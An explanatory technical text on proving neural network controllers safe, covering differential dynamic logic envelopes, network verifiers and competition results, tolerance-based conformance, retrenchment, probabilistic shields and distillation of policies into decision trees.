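Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call their method VerSAILLE. It starts from an envelope that somebody has already proved safe in differential dynamic logic, in a statement of the form

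start → [(envelope ; motion)*] safe

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star allows any number of control cycles. For the toy car, the start condition and the safety condition are both p > 0. The proof also needs an invariant, which is a condition that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is also p > 0.

ModelPlex then derives the monitor condition from the envelope, just as for a shell. Instead of having a shell evaluate it in every cycle, the engineers give it to a network verifier beforehand. Writing N(p) for the network's output, the verifier has to prove

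p > 0 → p + T·N(p) > 0

or, in general, that the invariant implies the monitor condition. It does this by searching for an input that satisfies the invariant and leads to an output that fails the condition. Only states inside the invariant matter. The network's output at p = −3 can be anything, because the car never gets there.

If the search finds nothing, the envelope permits every velocity that the network picks inside the invariant, so the envelope's safety proof applies to the network too. The guarantee holds for any number of cycles and needs no runtime check.

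There is a gap to close between the two tools. The conclusion is a statement in differential dynamic logic, which can only talk about programs in its own language, and the network is a file of weights. Teuber and colleagues therefore define a program that reads p, writes v and has exactly the network's input-output behaviour. They call it the network's nondeterministic mirror. Nobody runs this program or reasons through it line by line. It is there so that the final theorem,

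start → [(mirror ; motion)*] safe

has a precise meaning. The verifier's result shows that every step the mirror can take from a state in the invariant is also a step of the envelope, which is a refinement. The theorem covers most common kinds of network, including those with smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

Prebet and colleagues point out that verifying the network itself is useful where no obvious fallback controller exists, since a monitor would then have nothing to switch to. A failed proof can also reveal unsafe behaviour that never shows up in a simulator.

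### How a verifier settles the question

Most control networks consist of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum z and outputs 0 if z is negative and z otherwise. Once we fix which of these two cases applies to every neuron, the network is a linear function, and checking a linear condition on it is easy. But a network with 270 neurons has up to 2²⁷⁰ combinations of cases, so a verifier has to avoid checking them one by one.

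It first calculates a range for each z. If the range doesn't include zero, the neuron has only one possible case. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the verifier can replace the neuron with straight lines that enclose it:

max(0, z) ≥ 0,  max(0, z) ≥ z,  max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

A linear relaxation of a network includes every value that each neuron can produce, along with some that it can't. A condition that holds for the relaxation therefore holds for the network, but if the condition fails for the relaxation, the network may still meet it.

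The network f in the last section matched the cautious driver at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres and still drove into the wall from 1.5. Reversing the signs of its last three terms gives

g(p) = −max(0, p) + 4·max(0, p − 1) − 8·max(0, p − 1.5) + 4·max(0, p − 2)

This network matches the same four examples, but at 1.5 its velocity is +0.5, away from the wall. With T = 0.5, the verifier has to show that p + 0.5·g(p) is always positive. For p between 1 and 4, the first two neurons have only one case, and the expression becomes

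2.5p − 2 − 4r + 2s,  with r = max(0, p − 1.5) and s = max(0, p − 2)

The relaxation allows r to be as large as 5(p − 1)/6. The lowest value of the expression is then −1/3, at p = 2, so the proof fails. The verifier runs the real network at p = 2 and gets 1, so the counterexample is false. It then splits the problem into two cases for r. For p from 1 to 1.5, r is 0 and the expression is at least 0.5. For p from 1.5 to 4, r is p − 1.5 and the expression is at least 1. Below 1 and above 4, g(p) is −p and the expression is p/2. So g satisfies SAFE for every p > 0.

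For f, the same procedure raises an alarm at p = 1.5, and running the network there gives −0.25, which confirms the alarm. The verifier can therefore distinguish the two networks even though they have identical scores on the driver's examples.

Alternating between bounds and splits is called branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools that did best in that year's round of the annual competition all use this method and calculate the bounds on graphics processors.

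No known method avoids an explosion of splits in every case, because a network can encode a 3-SAT problem. Such a problem asks whether a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" can all be made true by setting each variable to 0 or 1. A single neuron can check this clause by computing max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A few more neurons can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The problem has a solution exactly when some input makes all these neurons output zero. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every NP problem, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This limit concerns the worst case, and four tools in the competition solved an entire set of 100 such problems with up to 100 variables.

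### Aircraft, cruise control and a Zeppelin

Unlike the toy formula, real envelopes are usually nonlinear, because a braking distance contains v². They also often join many cases with "and" and "or". In 2024, the standard verifiers accepted only linear conditions in a fixed layout. Teuber and colleagues built a tool called NCubeV to work around these limits with an algorithm they call Mosaic.

Mosaic splits the input space into regions where the condition has the required layout, encloses each curve between straight lines, and passes the pieces to an ordinary verifier, nnenum. The enclosures cause false alarms, which Mosaic rules out with an exact check. A ReLU network is linear in some region around any suspected counterexample, so a solver can check the original curved condition there using only the network's few inputs as variables, rather than its hundreds of neurons. In the largest case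 study, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, while simply expanding the condition could have produced 39 trillion.

That study concerned networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. Other researchers had trained them for a version of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and picks one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The previous advisory determines which network is used. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from an existing proof and checked eight networks for every relative height up to 8,000 feet, every vertical speed up to 100 feet per second and every time to closest approach from 6 to 40 seconds, with the other aircraft in level flight.

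They proved two of the eight networks safe, in 21 and 17 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and listing all the regions where they failed took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one failure, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network reverses this to a descent, and six seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide. The proofs leave out the advisory "clear of conflict". A less thorough search also found failures in the two networks proved safe when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

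On an adaptive cruise control problem, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list its failures. A network that steered a Zeppelin in gusty wind did very well on average, but the verifier showed that rare gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space. Prebet and colleagues later found many counterexamples in two highway-driving networks as well. Teuber and colleagues write that a shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time is holding up further case studies. So the method has mostly produced good evidence that particular networks are unsafe, which is useful, but a team that wants to drop its shell is hoping for proof that its network is safe.

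Engineers can use the complete lists of failures, unlike a single counterexample, to retrain the network on the failing regions or to keep a fallback controller only for those regions.

### How large a network can be

Verifiers have become much faster. One of the competition's oldest problem sets has 45 aircraft networks of 300 neurons each and 186 properties to check. When researchers first tried these checks, some took days and some never finished. In July 2026, three tools completed all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check, finding that 139 properties hold and 47 don't.

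The 2026 results on control are also strong, though the problems are small. Three tools settled all 12 questions about safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, where the property has to hold across the whole state space. Two tools settled all 80 questions about whether a network keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, but a second small network stands in for the quadrotor's physics, so the proofs apply only to that stand-in. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new specification language allows nonlinear conditions. NCubeV had to work around the lack of such support. One tool answered all 50 questions in a nonlinear cruise-control set.

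The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of weights than on how much of the input space the question covers and how many neurons can switch case within that region. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each concerned small changes to the pixels of a single picture. It settled only 38 out of 60 questions on a benchmark of much smaller image networks, which the organisers had partly filled with questions that α,β-CROWN couldn't answer in 1,000 seconds. SAFE covers the whole input space. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues put the frontier for properties of that kind at 270 neurons.

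Another group of tools analyses the network and the physics together by computing every state that the system could reach. They don't need a proved envelope, but their guarantees cover only a set length of time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 problems, with no network larger than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. All four tools took no more than about three seconds to prove that a car with a five-layer cruise controller keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front starts to slow down. For a quadrotor controller, one tool took 33 seconds, another took almost an hour, and a third couldn't settle it. Although the dynamics of a docking spacecraft are simple, no tool could prove that it kept to its speed limit for 40 seconds, because the limit depends nonlinearly on distance. The set of solved problems had hardly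 changed since 2025.

### Metres outside, numbers from 0 to 1 inside

Networks usually train better if their inputs are scaled to a small range, so somebody has to translate between the metres in the specification and the bare numbers the network receives. The team may also write the requirement three times, as a score for training, a query for the verifier and a lemma in the proof about the rest of the system. If the three versions differ, each tool can succeed without the system being safe.

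*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes the "embedding gap", the missing link between a proof about the network and a proof about the program around it. The paper's tool, also called Vehicle, lets engineers write the requirement once, in real units, and include the scaling in it. The compiler turns the requirement into a loss function for the training library TensorFlow, queries for the verifier Marabou and code for the proof assistant Agda.

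In their example, a car drives along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. Its sensor can be off by 0.25 metres, and the network gets the current and the previous reading, y and y₀, and returns a change in velocity, u. An Agda proof shows that the car never leaves the road as long as the wind doesn't shift too quickly and the controller satisfies

|y| < 3.25 and |y₀| < 3.25 → |u + 2y − y₀| < 1.25

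The network's inputs are x = (y + 4)/8 and x₀ = (y₀ + 4)/8, which map readings between −4 and 4 metres to the range from 0 to 1. Substituting y = 8x − 4 and y₀ = 8x₀ − 4 gives the queries that Marabou receives. It has to show that, when x and x₀ are both between 0.09375 and 0.90625, neither of these can happen:

16x − 8x₀ + u ≤ 2.75
16x − 8x₀ + u ≥ 5.25

A specialist in vehicle dynamics could review the line in metres. Few people would notice a wrong digit in the other two lines, which Vehicle users don't have to write.

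The loss function is used because networks often fail to learn a requirement from examples alone. For the toy car, one could add max(0, −(p + T·v)) to the training loss, which penalises a velocity more the further it breaks the envelope. A low penalty on the training data does not prove that the network meets the requirement, but it makes later verification more likely to succeed.

The compiler eliminates the variables in metres using two methods for linear constraints, which work for scaling because it is linear. Teuber and colleagues objected in 2024 that Vehicle could import only linear properties, which rules out most envelopes that include a braking distance.

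### Checking every state

If the controller has a finite number of possible inputs, the team can check every one instead of using a more sophisticated algorithm. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, did this for controllers that another algorithm had already computed. That algorithm divides the state space into cells and solves the same kind of game against the environment as shield synthesis, to produce a table of safe actions for each cell. The table is correct but often far too large for the chip that has to use it.

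Majumdar and colleagues train a network on the whole table, then run it on every cell. Where it picks a forbidden action, they add the cell and a correct action to a short list of exceptions. The finished controller checks the list first and uses the network only if the cell isn't there. On their test problems, this controller took about 7,000 times less memory on average than the original table.

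Suppose the toy car's position is rounded down to the nearest 0.1 metres before it reaches the bad network f. Rounding down is safe here because the car is never closer to the wall than the rounded position. There are 30 cells between 1 and 4 metres, and f breaks the envelope in three of them, at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. Adding a list that gives velocity 0 for those three cells repairs the controller. The result rule now holds for every cell, and the engineers have checked this by running the network, without reasoning about its weights.

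This is exact refinement, and it holds even if the network is badly trained, because poor training only makes the list longer. The aircraft networks had no such list. They also began as compressed versions of an enormous table, and Majumdar and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed they would give the same advice as the table.

The obstacle is the number of cells. Five inputs with 100 cells each make ten billion combinations, and every further input multiplies that by 100. In this design, the table already contained the safe behaviour, and the network only compresses the table.

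### Which properties are within reach

A verifier can prove some properties that a VDM postcondition cannot express. The competition includes properties that compare two runs of the same network, such as whether a larger input always leads to a larger output.

Camera images remain a problem, though researchers have a partial workaround. One set of questions in the competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Its designers put an image generator in front of the network, so the combined network takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. With four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, nine tools answered all 60 questions. But, as with Seshia and colleagues' rendering function, the proofs cover only the images the generator can produce.

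The view holds up well for a controller with a few physical inputs and a proved envelope. Like a shell, the proof guarantees safety but not progress. Its advantage over a shell is that nothing interrupts the network while it runs.

### What voids the proof

Retraining voids it first, like any proof about particular weights, so every update means running the verifier again.

The code around the network can also change while the weights stay the same. Suppose an update to the sensor's driver makes it report feet instead of metres. At 1 metre from the wall, the safe network g receives 3.28 and returns −3.28 metres per second, and the car hits the wall within a third of a second. The formula that the verifier proved is still true of g. A shell with its own reading in metres would have rejected the command. Output scaling is just as easy to lose. In one problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe,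 the command is the network's output minus 10 for one controller and the output times 11 for the other two.

The proof also depends on the control rate. Three of the tools in the comparison proved that a network brings a pendulum into its target range when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth models the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails.

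Rounding is harder to handle. Most verifiers assume real-number arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. In the nonlinear cruise-control set, α,β-CROWN reported that 34 properties hold and 16 fail, but two other tools each found 17 failures. So one tool proved at least one property for which another found a counterexample, and the judges marked neither result as wrong. The rules allow this if the counterexample breaks the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, which is presumably what happened.

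Engineers can leave a margin larger than any rounding error, or verify the arithmetic that the chip will perform. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists tools for quantised networks, whose weights are rounded to a few bits to save memory, and general-purpose software verifiers that people have applied to networks. A proof about the original weights doesn't carry over to a quantised copy, because the copy is a different network.

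The verifier itself may also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, a later version of the tool inside NCubeV. Some of these are invalid counterexamples, which waste time but don't certify an unsafe network. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, and its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers want every claim that a property holds to eventually come with a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, engineers have to trust a large, fast-changing verifier, whereas VeriPhy's users trust two small prover cores and a short list of other parts.

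Finally, the theorem still assumes that a command arrives at least every T seconds, but removing the shell also removes the timer and fallback controller that handled late commands.

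## The view that refinement should give way to a weaker relation

Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a controller that already works, because the copy runs faster or needs less memory. Attala mentions the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which use about a thousandth of the storage of the system they were meant to replace. But training rarely produces an exact copy. If the old controller returns 0.40 for some input and the network returns 0.41, the network doesn't refine the old controller, even if no user could notice the difference.

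Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, conclude that refinement alone is inadequate for neural networks because their outputs can contain errors. They keep the old controller as the specification but weaken the relation that the network must satisfy with it.

A weaker relation is easy to define, but one that keeps transitivity and monotonicity is harder to find. Transitivity lets engineers work in several steps, and monotonicity lets them put a component they have proved separately into a larger system. Small errors can also build up, because a controller runs thousands of times and each run starts from the state the last one left the machine in.

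### Conformance within a tolerance

Attala, Yan and their co-authors work with RoboChart, a modelling language in which engineers draw robot software as diagrams of communicating controllers. A tool translates the diagrams into Circus, which combines Z with CSP, a language for describing processes that exchange messages. The neural network is also modelled as a Circus process. Each neuron is a smaller process that multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and sends on the result. Engineers can then compare the network with a conventional controller, or swap one for the other in the model of the whole robot.

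Let Q be the conventional controller, N the network, and tc a chosen set of output channels. Conformance within a tolerance ε means

N conf(ε, tc) Q  ⇔  Approx(ε, tc, Q) ⊑ N

Approx widens the specification. Wherever Q could send a value y on one of the chosen channels, the widened version may send any value within ε of y. Everything else stays exact, including the order of the messages and the values on the other channels. For an operation in VDM that returns a velocity v, the widened postcondition would be

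∃w · post-Q(p, w) ∧ |v − w| ≤ ε

So this is still ordinary refinement, but of a looser specification, and it keeps much of refinement's transitivity. For an earlier version of the method, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock proved in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* that if P ⊑ Q and N conforms to Q within ε, then N conforms to P within ε. A team can therefore take any number of exact steps before introducing the network. Two approximate steps also combine, but their tolerances add up. If a network is within 0.085 of the controller and a compressed copy is within 0.01 of the network, the copy is within 0.095 of the controller.

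### The Segway study

Their example is the Segway robot mentioned earlier, which has to keep its balance. One of its conventional controllers takes the error in the robot's angle, x₁, and the change in that error, x₂, and returns P·x₁ + D·x₂, where P and D are constants. The network that replaces it has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. To prove that it conforms, it is enough to show that for all inputs in the permitted range

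|N(x₁, x₂) − (P·x₁ + D·x₂)| ≤ ε

The researchers used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that an inequality of this form implies conformance for any network and controller of the kinds they allow, so nobody has to repeat the reasoning about messages for each new network. The network verifier Marabou then checks the inequality for the network's actual weights.

The researchers split the problem into boxes that Marabou checks separately. They scale the values to lie between 0 and 1 and divide the range of each input into 100 intervals. Each box combines one interval for x₁ with one for x₂. The controller's output rises with both inputs, so within a box it has its lowest value, L, at one corner and its highest, H, at the opposite corner. Marabou searches the box for an input where N ≥ L + ε or N ≤ H − ε. If there is none, the network's output is within ε of every value the controller takes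 in that box. The boxes must be small enough that H − L is less than 2ε, because otherwise the search always finds such an input. The two inputs give 10,000 boxes, and each further input would multiply that by 100.

The earlier version of the method swapped the corners and searched for N ≤ L − ε or N ≥ H + ε. That test is too weak, because a network can pass it with an error of nearly ε + (H − L).

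The proof succeeded with ε = 0.085, or 8.5 per cent of the range, which is a large error for such a simple task. A single hidden neuron with the right weights can compute P·x₁ + D·x₂ exactly, so the error comes from training and not from the size of the network. When the researchers rounded the network's values coarsely enough for an automatic model checker to handle, they could prove exact refinement in both directions, so whether the two controllers count as equal depends on the precision used.

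The example is an adequate test of the method, although two multiplications and an addition do not require a network. The more serious limitation is that the specification was the conventional controller itself. There is no such controller to copy for spotting pedestrians or driving across a city. Attala and colleagues limit this part of their work to control and leave out recognition. Where a good controller exists, the network can need less computation, but the proof only shows that it is almost as good as that controller.

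### Putting the network back into the robot

For the original robot, the researchers had proved that with certain settings the motor speeds equal the measured angle times P. With the network in place, the speeds equal that product only within a tolerance. Working out how the imprecision spreads through the rest of the software is future work.

Let F(X) be the robot's software with component X inside. If N conforms to Q, monotonicity shows that F(N) refines F with the widened Q inside, but not that F(N) is within ε of F(Q). That depends on what F does with the component's output. If F doubles the output, the tolerance doubles. If F brakes fully whenever the output is above 0.5 and otherwise not at all, an error of 0.085 can change the result from full braking to none, or the reverse, for any output between 0.415 and 0.585.

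A safety margin can absorb the tolerance if the specification is an envelope. The toy car must satisfy p + T·v > 0. Suppose the engineers instead require p + T·v > T·ε. Any velocity within ε of one that meets this stricter condition still meets the original one, so a network that conforms to the stricter specification refines SAFE exactly. With T = 0.5 seconds and ε = 0.085 metres per second, the margin is 4.25 centimetres. When the car is closer to the wall than that, the stricter specification forbids a velocity of 0, because a network that is supposed to return 0 could return −0.085 and hit the wall within one cycle.

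### How errors build up in a control loop

The Segway's controller prescribes one output for each input, so its specification has no margin to absorb the error. Imagine two identical robots that start in the same position, one with the conventional controller and one with the network. After one cycle they differ slightly, so in the next cycle their controllers also receive different inputs. Let e be the difference between the robots' states. Suppose that under the conventional controller any difference changes by at most a factor of a per cycle, and that the network's error adds at most ε. Then

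e′ ≤ a·e + ε

and after n cycles the difference is at most ε·(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). For ε = 0.085, this gives the following limits:

| Cycles | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1.70 | 4.87 |
| 50 | 0.846 | 4.25 | 98.9 |

With a factor of 0.9, the difference always stays below 0.085/(1 − 0.9) = 0.85. With a factor of 1.1, the same network and proof of conformance allow a difference of almost 100 after 50 cycles, or five seconds of balancing at ten cycles a second.

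The factor a describes how the robot moves under its conventional controller. A network verifier can't compute it from the weights, and a RoboChart model of the software doesn't contain it, because engineers describe the robot's physical behaviour in a separate notation.

### Approximate simulation

Control theorists deal with this build-up directly, using a relation called an approximate simulation. It is a set of pairs, each matching a state of the real system with a state of a simpler model. The outputs of matched states must differ by at most ε, and for every step the real system can take from a matched pair, the model must have a step that leads to another matched pair. In the "alternating" version, a controller picks the input, and the second condition must hold for every disturbance.

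Here ε limits the difference at all times, not just after one call. For a factor of 0.9, the pairs of states that differ by at most 0.85 meet the second condition, because 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.085 equals 0.85. For a factor of 1.1, no distance works, because 1.1·e + 0.085 is always more than e. Proving an approximate simulation therefore includes proving something about the physics.

Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, point out that the methods that make the approximation work both from system to model and from model to system all require some form of incremental stability. Roughly, this means that two runs with the same inputs get closer over time, as they do when the factor is below 1.

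They avoid this requirement for monotone systems, in which a larger state, input or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. Traffic flow is one application. Their relation only limits the error in one direction:

output of the real system ≤ output of the model + ε

If a controller keeps the queue in the model below 40 cars and ε is 2, the real queue stays below 42. This suits specifications where a smaller value is never worse. The tolerances again add over successive design steps, giving ε₁ + ε₂ for two steps.

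The relation also requires that every input smaller than an acceptable one be acceptable too. The resulting controller can therefore allow several inputs, like a control envelope, and a network could choose among them. Saoud and colleagues build two simplified models of the system. A controller for the first can be turned into a controller for the real system. If no controller exists for the second, none exists for the real system, so engineers know when to stop searching. They can narrow the gap between the two models by dividing the state space more finely.

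### Inexact sensors instead of inexact outputs

Simulation relations tend to assume that the controller has access to the machine's exact state. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give an example where the controller receives only the grid cell containing the state. Two states lie in the same cell, and input 1 leads out of one while input 0 leads out of the other. The simulation relation holds because a suitable input exists for each state, but the controller can't determine from the cell alone which input to use.

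Their alternative, a feedback refinement relation, requires the same input to work for the whole cell. Let x be a state in cell q, and let u be an input that the simplified model permits in q. Then the real system must also accept u in state x, and

cells that the real system can reach from x under u ⊆ successors of q under u in the model

Suppose the toy car's cells are 0.1 metres wide and T = 0.5. At a velocity of −1.1, a car that starts between 1.5 and 1.6 metres ends between 0.95 and 1.05 metres, so the model must include two successors, the cells starting at 0.9 and 1.0, and a controller for the model must handle both.

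This relation is transitive and carries over to the control loop. Reissig and colleagues prove that when any controller designed for the model is connected to the real system through a device that reports the cell, it produces only behaviour that the model with that controller could also produce. They also prove that if this is true for every controller, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation, so the requirement is no stronger than it needs to be. The finished controller needs only the cell, whereas some earlier methods had to build in the model, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

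The theorem covers every controller, so it also covers a neural network that takes cells as input. The team still has to prove that the network keeps the model safe, but because the model is finite, the team can run the network on every cell, as Majumdar and colleagues did to find the exceptions to their tables. However, large cells in the model have many possible successors, and there may be no controller that handles all of them.

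This departs less from refinement than the name of its theory might suggest. The guarantee has no ε because the list of successors already includes the imprecision.

### Breaking the rule on the record

Some designs depart greatly from their specifications, but only in rare cases. *Retrenchment* (Banach and Poppleton, 1998) introduced a relation for such designs, and *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) explains it with a collection of numbers. The specification puts no limit on the collection's size, but the program stores it as a list of at most ten. When a user adds an eleventh number, the specified collection grows to eleven, while the program reports that the list is full and enters an overflow state. Refinement therefore fails, even though the limit is reasonable.

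Retrenchment adds two conditions to Jones's relational rule. Here rel(a, r) again means that the concrete state r represents the abstract state a:

rel(a, r) ∧ within ∧ post-R(r, r′) ⇒ ∃a′ · post-A(a, a′) ∧ (rel(a′, r′) ∨ concedes)

The *within* condition limits the cases the rule covers, and the *concedes* condition describes what may happen when the states stop matching. In the example, the *concedes* condition records that the list already held ten numbers, the program reported that the list was full, and the specified collection gained the new number anyway.

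If *concedes* is always false and *within* requires only that both systems receive the same input, the rule is close to ordinary refinement. If *concedes* is always true, the rule puts no real limit on how the two systems may differ. A retrenchment can therefore be no better than its concession, and Banach and colleagues insist that people who know the application must review it.

For the badly trained network f, which matched the cautious driver on every example, a valid concession would be that when p is between 4/3 and 1.6 metres, the car may end the cycle up to a quarter of a metre past the wall. This describes the network accurately, and any reviewer who read it would refuse to install the network. Writing the concession down helps with validation, but it doesn't make the car safer.

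Retrenchments combine over successive design steps, but the number of cases the combined concession must cover grows quickly. After two steps, it must allow for a breach in the first step, the second or both. After ten steps, there could be 1,023 such combinations.

Retrenchments combine much less well over time. The rule for the next operation assumes that the states match, and after a concession they may not. In the example, the user's reset empties the program's list, but the specification has no reset and still holds eleven numbers. The two match again only if someone also restarts the specified system. The usual induction, which shows that every run of the program corresponds to a run of the specification, cannot continue past the first concession. Banach and colleagues can repair it with extra restrictions, but these tend to exclude the designs that made retrenchment attractive. For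 a controller, the team would have to prove separately that the machine recovers after each conceded step.

### A small chance of failure

A team might also accept a network that is sometimes badly wrong, as long as this is rare enough. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan developed a theory of refinement for programs that make random choices. It gives each final state a numerical score and compares programs by the expected score they guarantee. C refines S if, for every starting state and every scoring, C guarantees at least as high an expected score as S. If safe states score 1 and all others 0, the expected score is the probability of ending in a safe state. This refinement relation is transitive, and the ordinary program constructs are monotonic with respect to it, so it keeps both properties that engineers rely on.

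A probabilistic relation fits a trained network awkwardly. Most control networks always return the same output for the same input, so the chance of failure on any given input is either 0 or 1. A failure rate of one in a million therefore measures how often the dangerous inputs occur. For a network that steers a car, this depends on the road, the weather and where the network has already steered, so the randomness has to come from a model of the surroundings.

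Suppose that such a model exists and that the chance of failure is at most one in a million at every step. A controller that runs ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so the chance of at least one failure in an hour is at most

36,000 × 0.000001 = 3.6 per cent

This bound holds even if the steps are not independent. If they are, the exact figure is about 3.5 per cent. After about 28 hours the bound reaches 100 per cent and is useless. To reach one failure in a million hours, the team would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per step. Supporting that figure by testing with 95 per cent confidence would take about 340 years of driving without a failure, even if every step were an independent sample.

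A shield can enforce a limit for a whole journey, but only at a price. The strict shields described earlier keep the system safe without interfering with any safe policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this is impossible in general once the specification permits some risk. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each next state for each action.)

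Their proof uses a model with five states. The agent lands in one of two states, each with probability 0.5, and in either state it can choose a safe action or a fatal one. The specification permits a 50 per cent chance of disaster. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of these states meets the specification exactly, but an agent that would choose it in both violates the specification. The shield has access only to the state where the agent has landed, so it can't distinguish these agents. If it blocks the fatal action in either state, it interferes with an agent that meets the specification, but if it allows the action in both, an agent that always chooses it is certain to fail.

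Heck and colleagues build a pessimistic shield by assuming the worst about the paths the agent didn't take. This shield is always safe, but in their experiments it permitted only what a shield with no tolerance for risk would permit. They also build an optimistic shield by assuming the best about those paths. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions in the experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. A third option is to build a safe shield gradually from records of what the agent has tried, allowing each new choice only if the total risk stays within the limit.

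Such shields can't always be combined safely. One shield could allow the fatal action in one of the two states, and another could allow it in the other state. Each is safe, but a shield that allows whatever either of them allows can lead to certain disaster. The timing of updates also matters. The guarantee holds if the shield learns between journeys, but if it starts permitting new choices during a journey, the result can be unsafe even though every version of the shield is safe. A strict specification tolerates no risk, so when an engineer combines two shields that keep the machine in the same set of recoverable states, there are no small allowed risks to add up.

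### Turning a tolerance into a guarantee

A weaker relation is most useful as an intermediate step, because users still want to know what the machine will never do. Suppose a balancing robot must never tilt by more than 10 degrees, its conventional controller provably keeps it within 8, and the network's error can add at most 0.1 degrees of tilt per cycle. By the earlier formula, the tilt of the robot with the network never differs from that of the robot with the conventional controller by more than 0.1/(1 − a) degrees. If the team can prove that a is at most 0.95, the difference is at most 2 degrees, and the robot with the network meets the original 10-degree limit. If a could be 0.96, the bound rises to 2.5 degrees and the proof fails.

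If the team only wants safety, it may do better to prove the network against an envelope, which doesn't require the network to resemble any particular controller. Closeness to a good controller guarantees performance, which neither an envelope nor a shell does. If the old controller provably brings the robot from 8 degrees to within 1 degree in two seconds, the network brings it to within 3 degrees in the same time. To get this guarantee, the team needs a conventional controller worth copying and a proof of the factor a that covers every position the robot can reach.

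## The view that AI should write the controller as verifiable code

A team with a conventional controller worth copying could install that controller instead of a network. The networks f and g imitated a cautious driver who approached the wall at v = −p, a rule that takes one line of code. With T = 0.5, the proof also takes one line: p + T·v = p − 0.5p = 0.5p, which is positive for every p > 0. The formula covers every position, so it can't fail between the examples as f did.

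For most machines that use a neural network, nobody has written the controller as verifiable code, either because it would take too long or because nobody knows how. Supporters of AI-written controllers want a model to search for the program, which would be accepted only if it is proved to meet its specification. A car, for example, would then run ordinary code without weights, and VDM's rules would apply to that code as they do to code written by a programmer.

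This approach doesn't require trusting the AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a language model's mistakes in a proof do no harm, because a small, verified checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. But the checker only compares a program with its specification, so it can't detect errors in the specification itself.

### Distilling a trained policy

The older route starts from a network that already drives well. VIPER, the algorithm in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), turns it into a decision tree, a series of simple tests that ends in an action. For the toy car, a tree might look like this:

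```
if p > 4 then return -3
else if p > 1.5 then return -1
else return 0
```

The proof needs one calculation per branch, for the position closest to the wall. The first branch leaves the car more than 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 metres from the wall, the second leaves it more than 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 metre away, and the third doesn't move it. A computer could check ten thousand branches the same way.

A tree that only copied the network's recorded journeys would make small mistakes, drift into positions the network never visited, and have no examples to follow there. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this in rounds. It runs the current tree, asks the network what it would have done in each state the tree reached, adds the answers to the data and trains a new tree. VIPER also gives each state a weight, as *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, explains:

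weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected score from state s, and Q(s, a) is its expected score if it takes action a first. Suppose choosing the worst velocity lowers the expected score by 1 point at 10 metres from the wall and by 100 points at half a metre. VIPER then samples the half-metre state 100 times as often as the 10-metre state, so the tree uses its branches where mistakes lose the most points.

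Distillation can reduce performance. The tree above parks the car between 1 and 1.5 metres from the wall, while the cautious driver keeps getting closer. Extra branches would narrow the difference but make the tree longer. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's but don't get the best performance for their size. VIPER also needs a fixed list of actions, so engineers would have to divide a steering angle into steps. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people can't follow the deep trees VIPER produces. This matters little for the proof, but it makes the tree hard to review for anything the specification left out.

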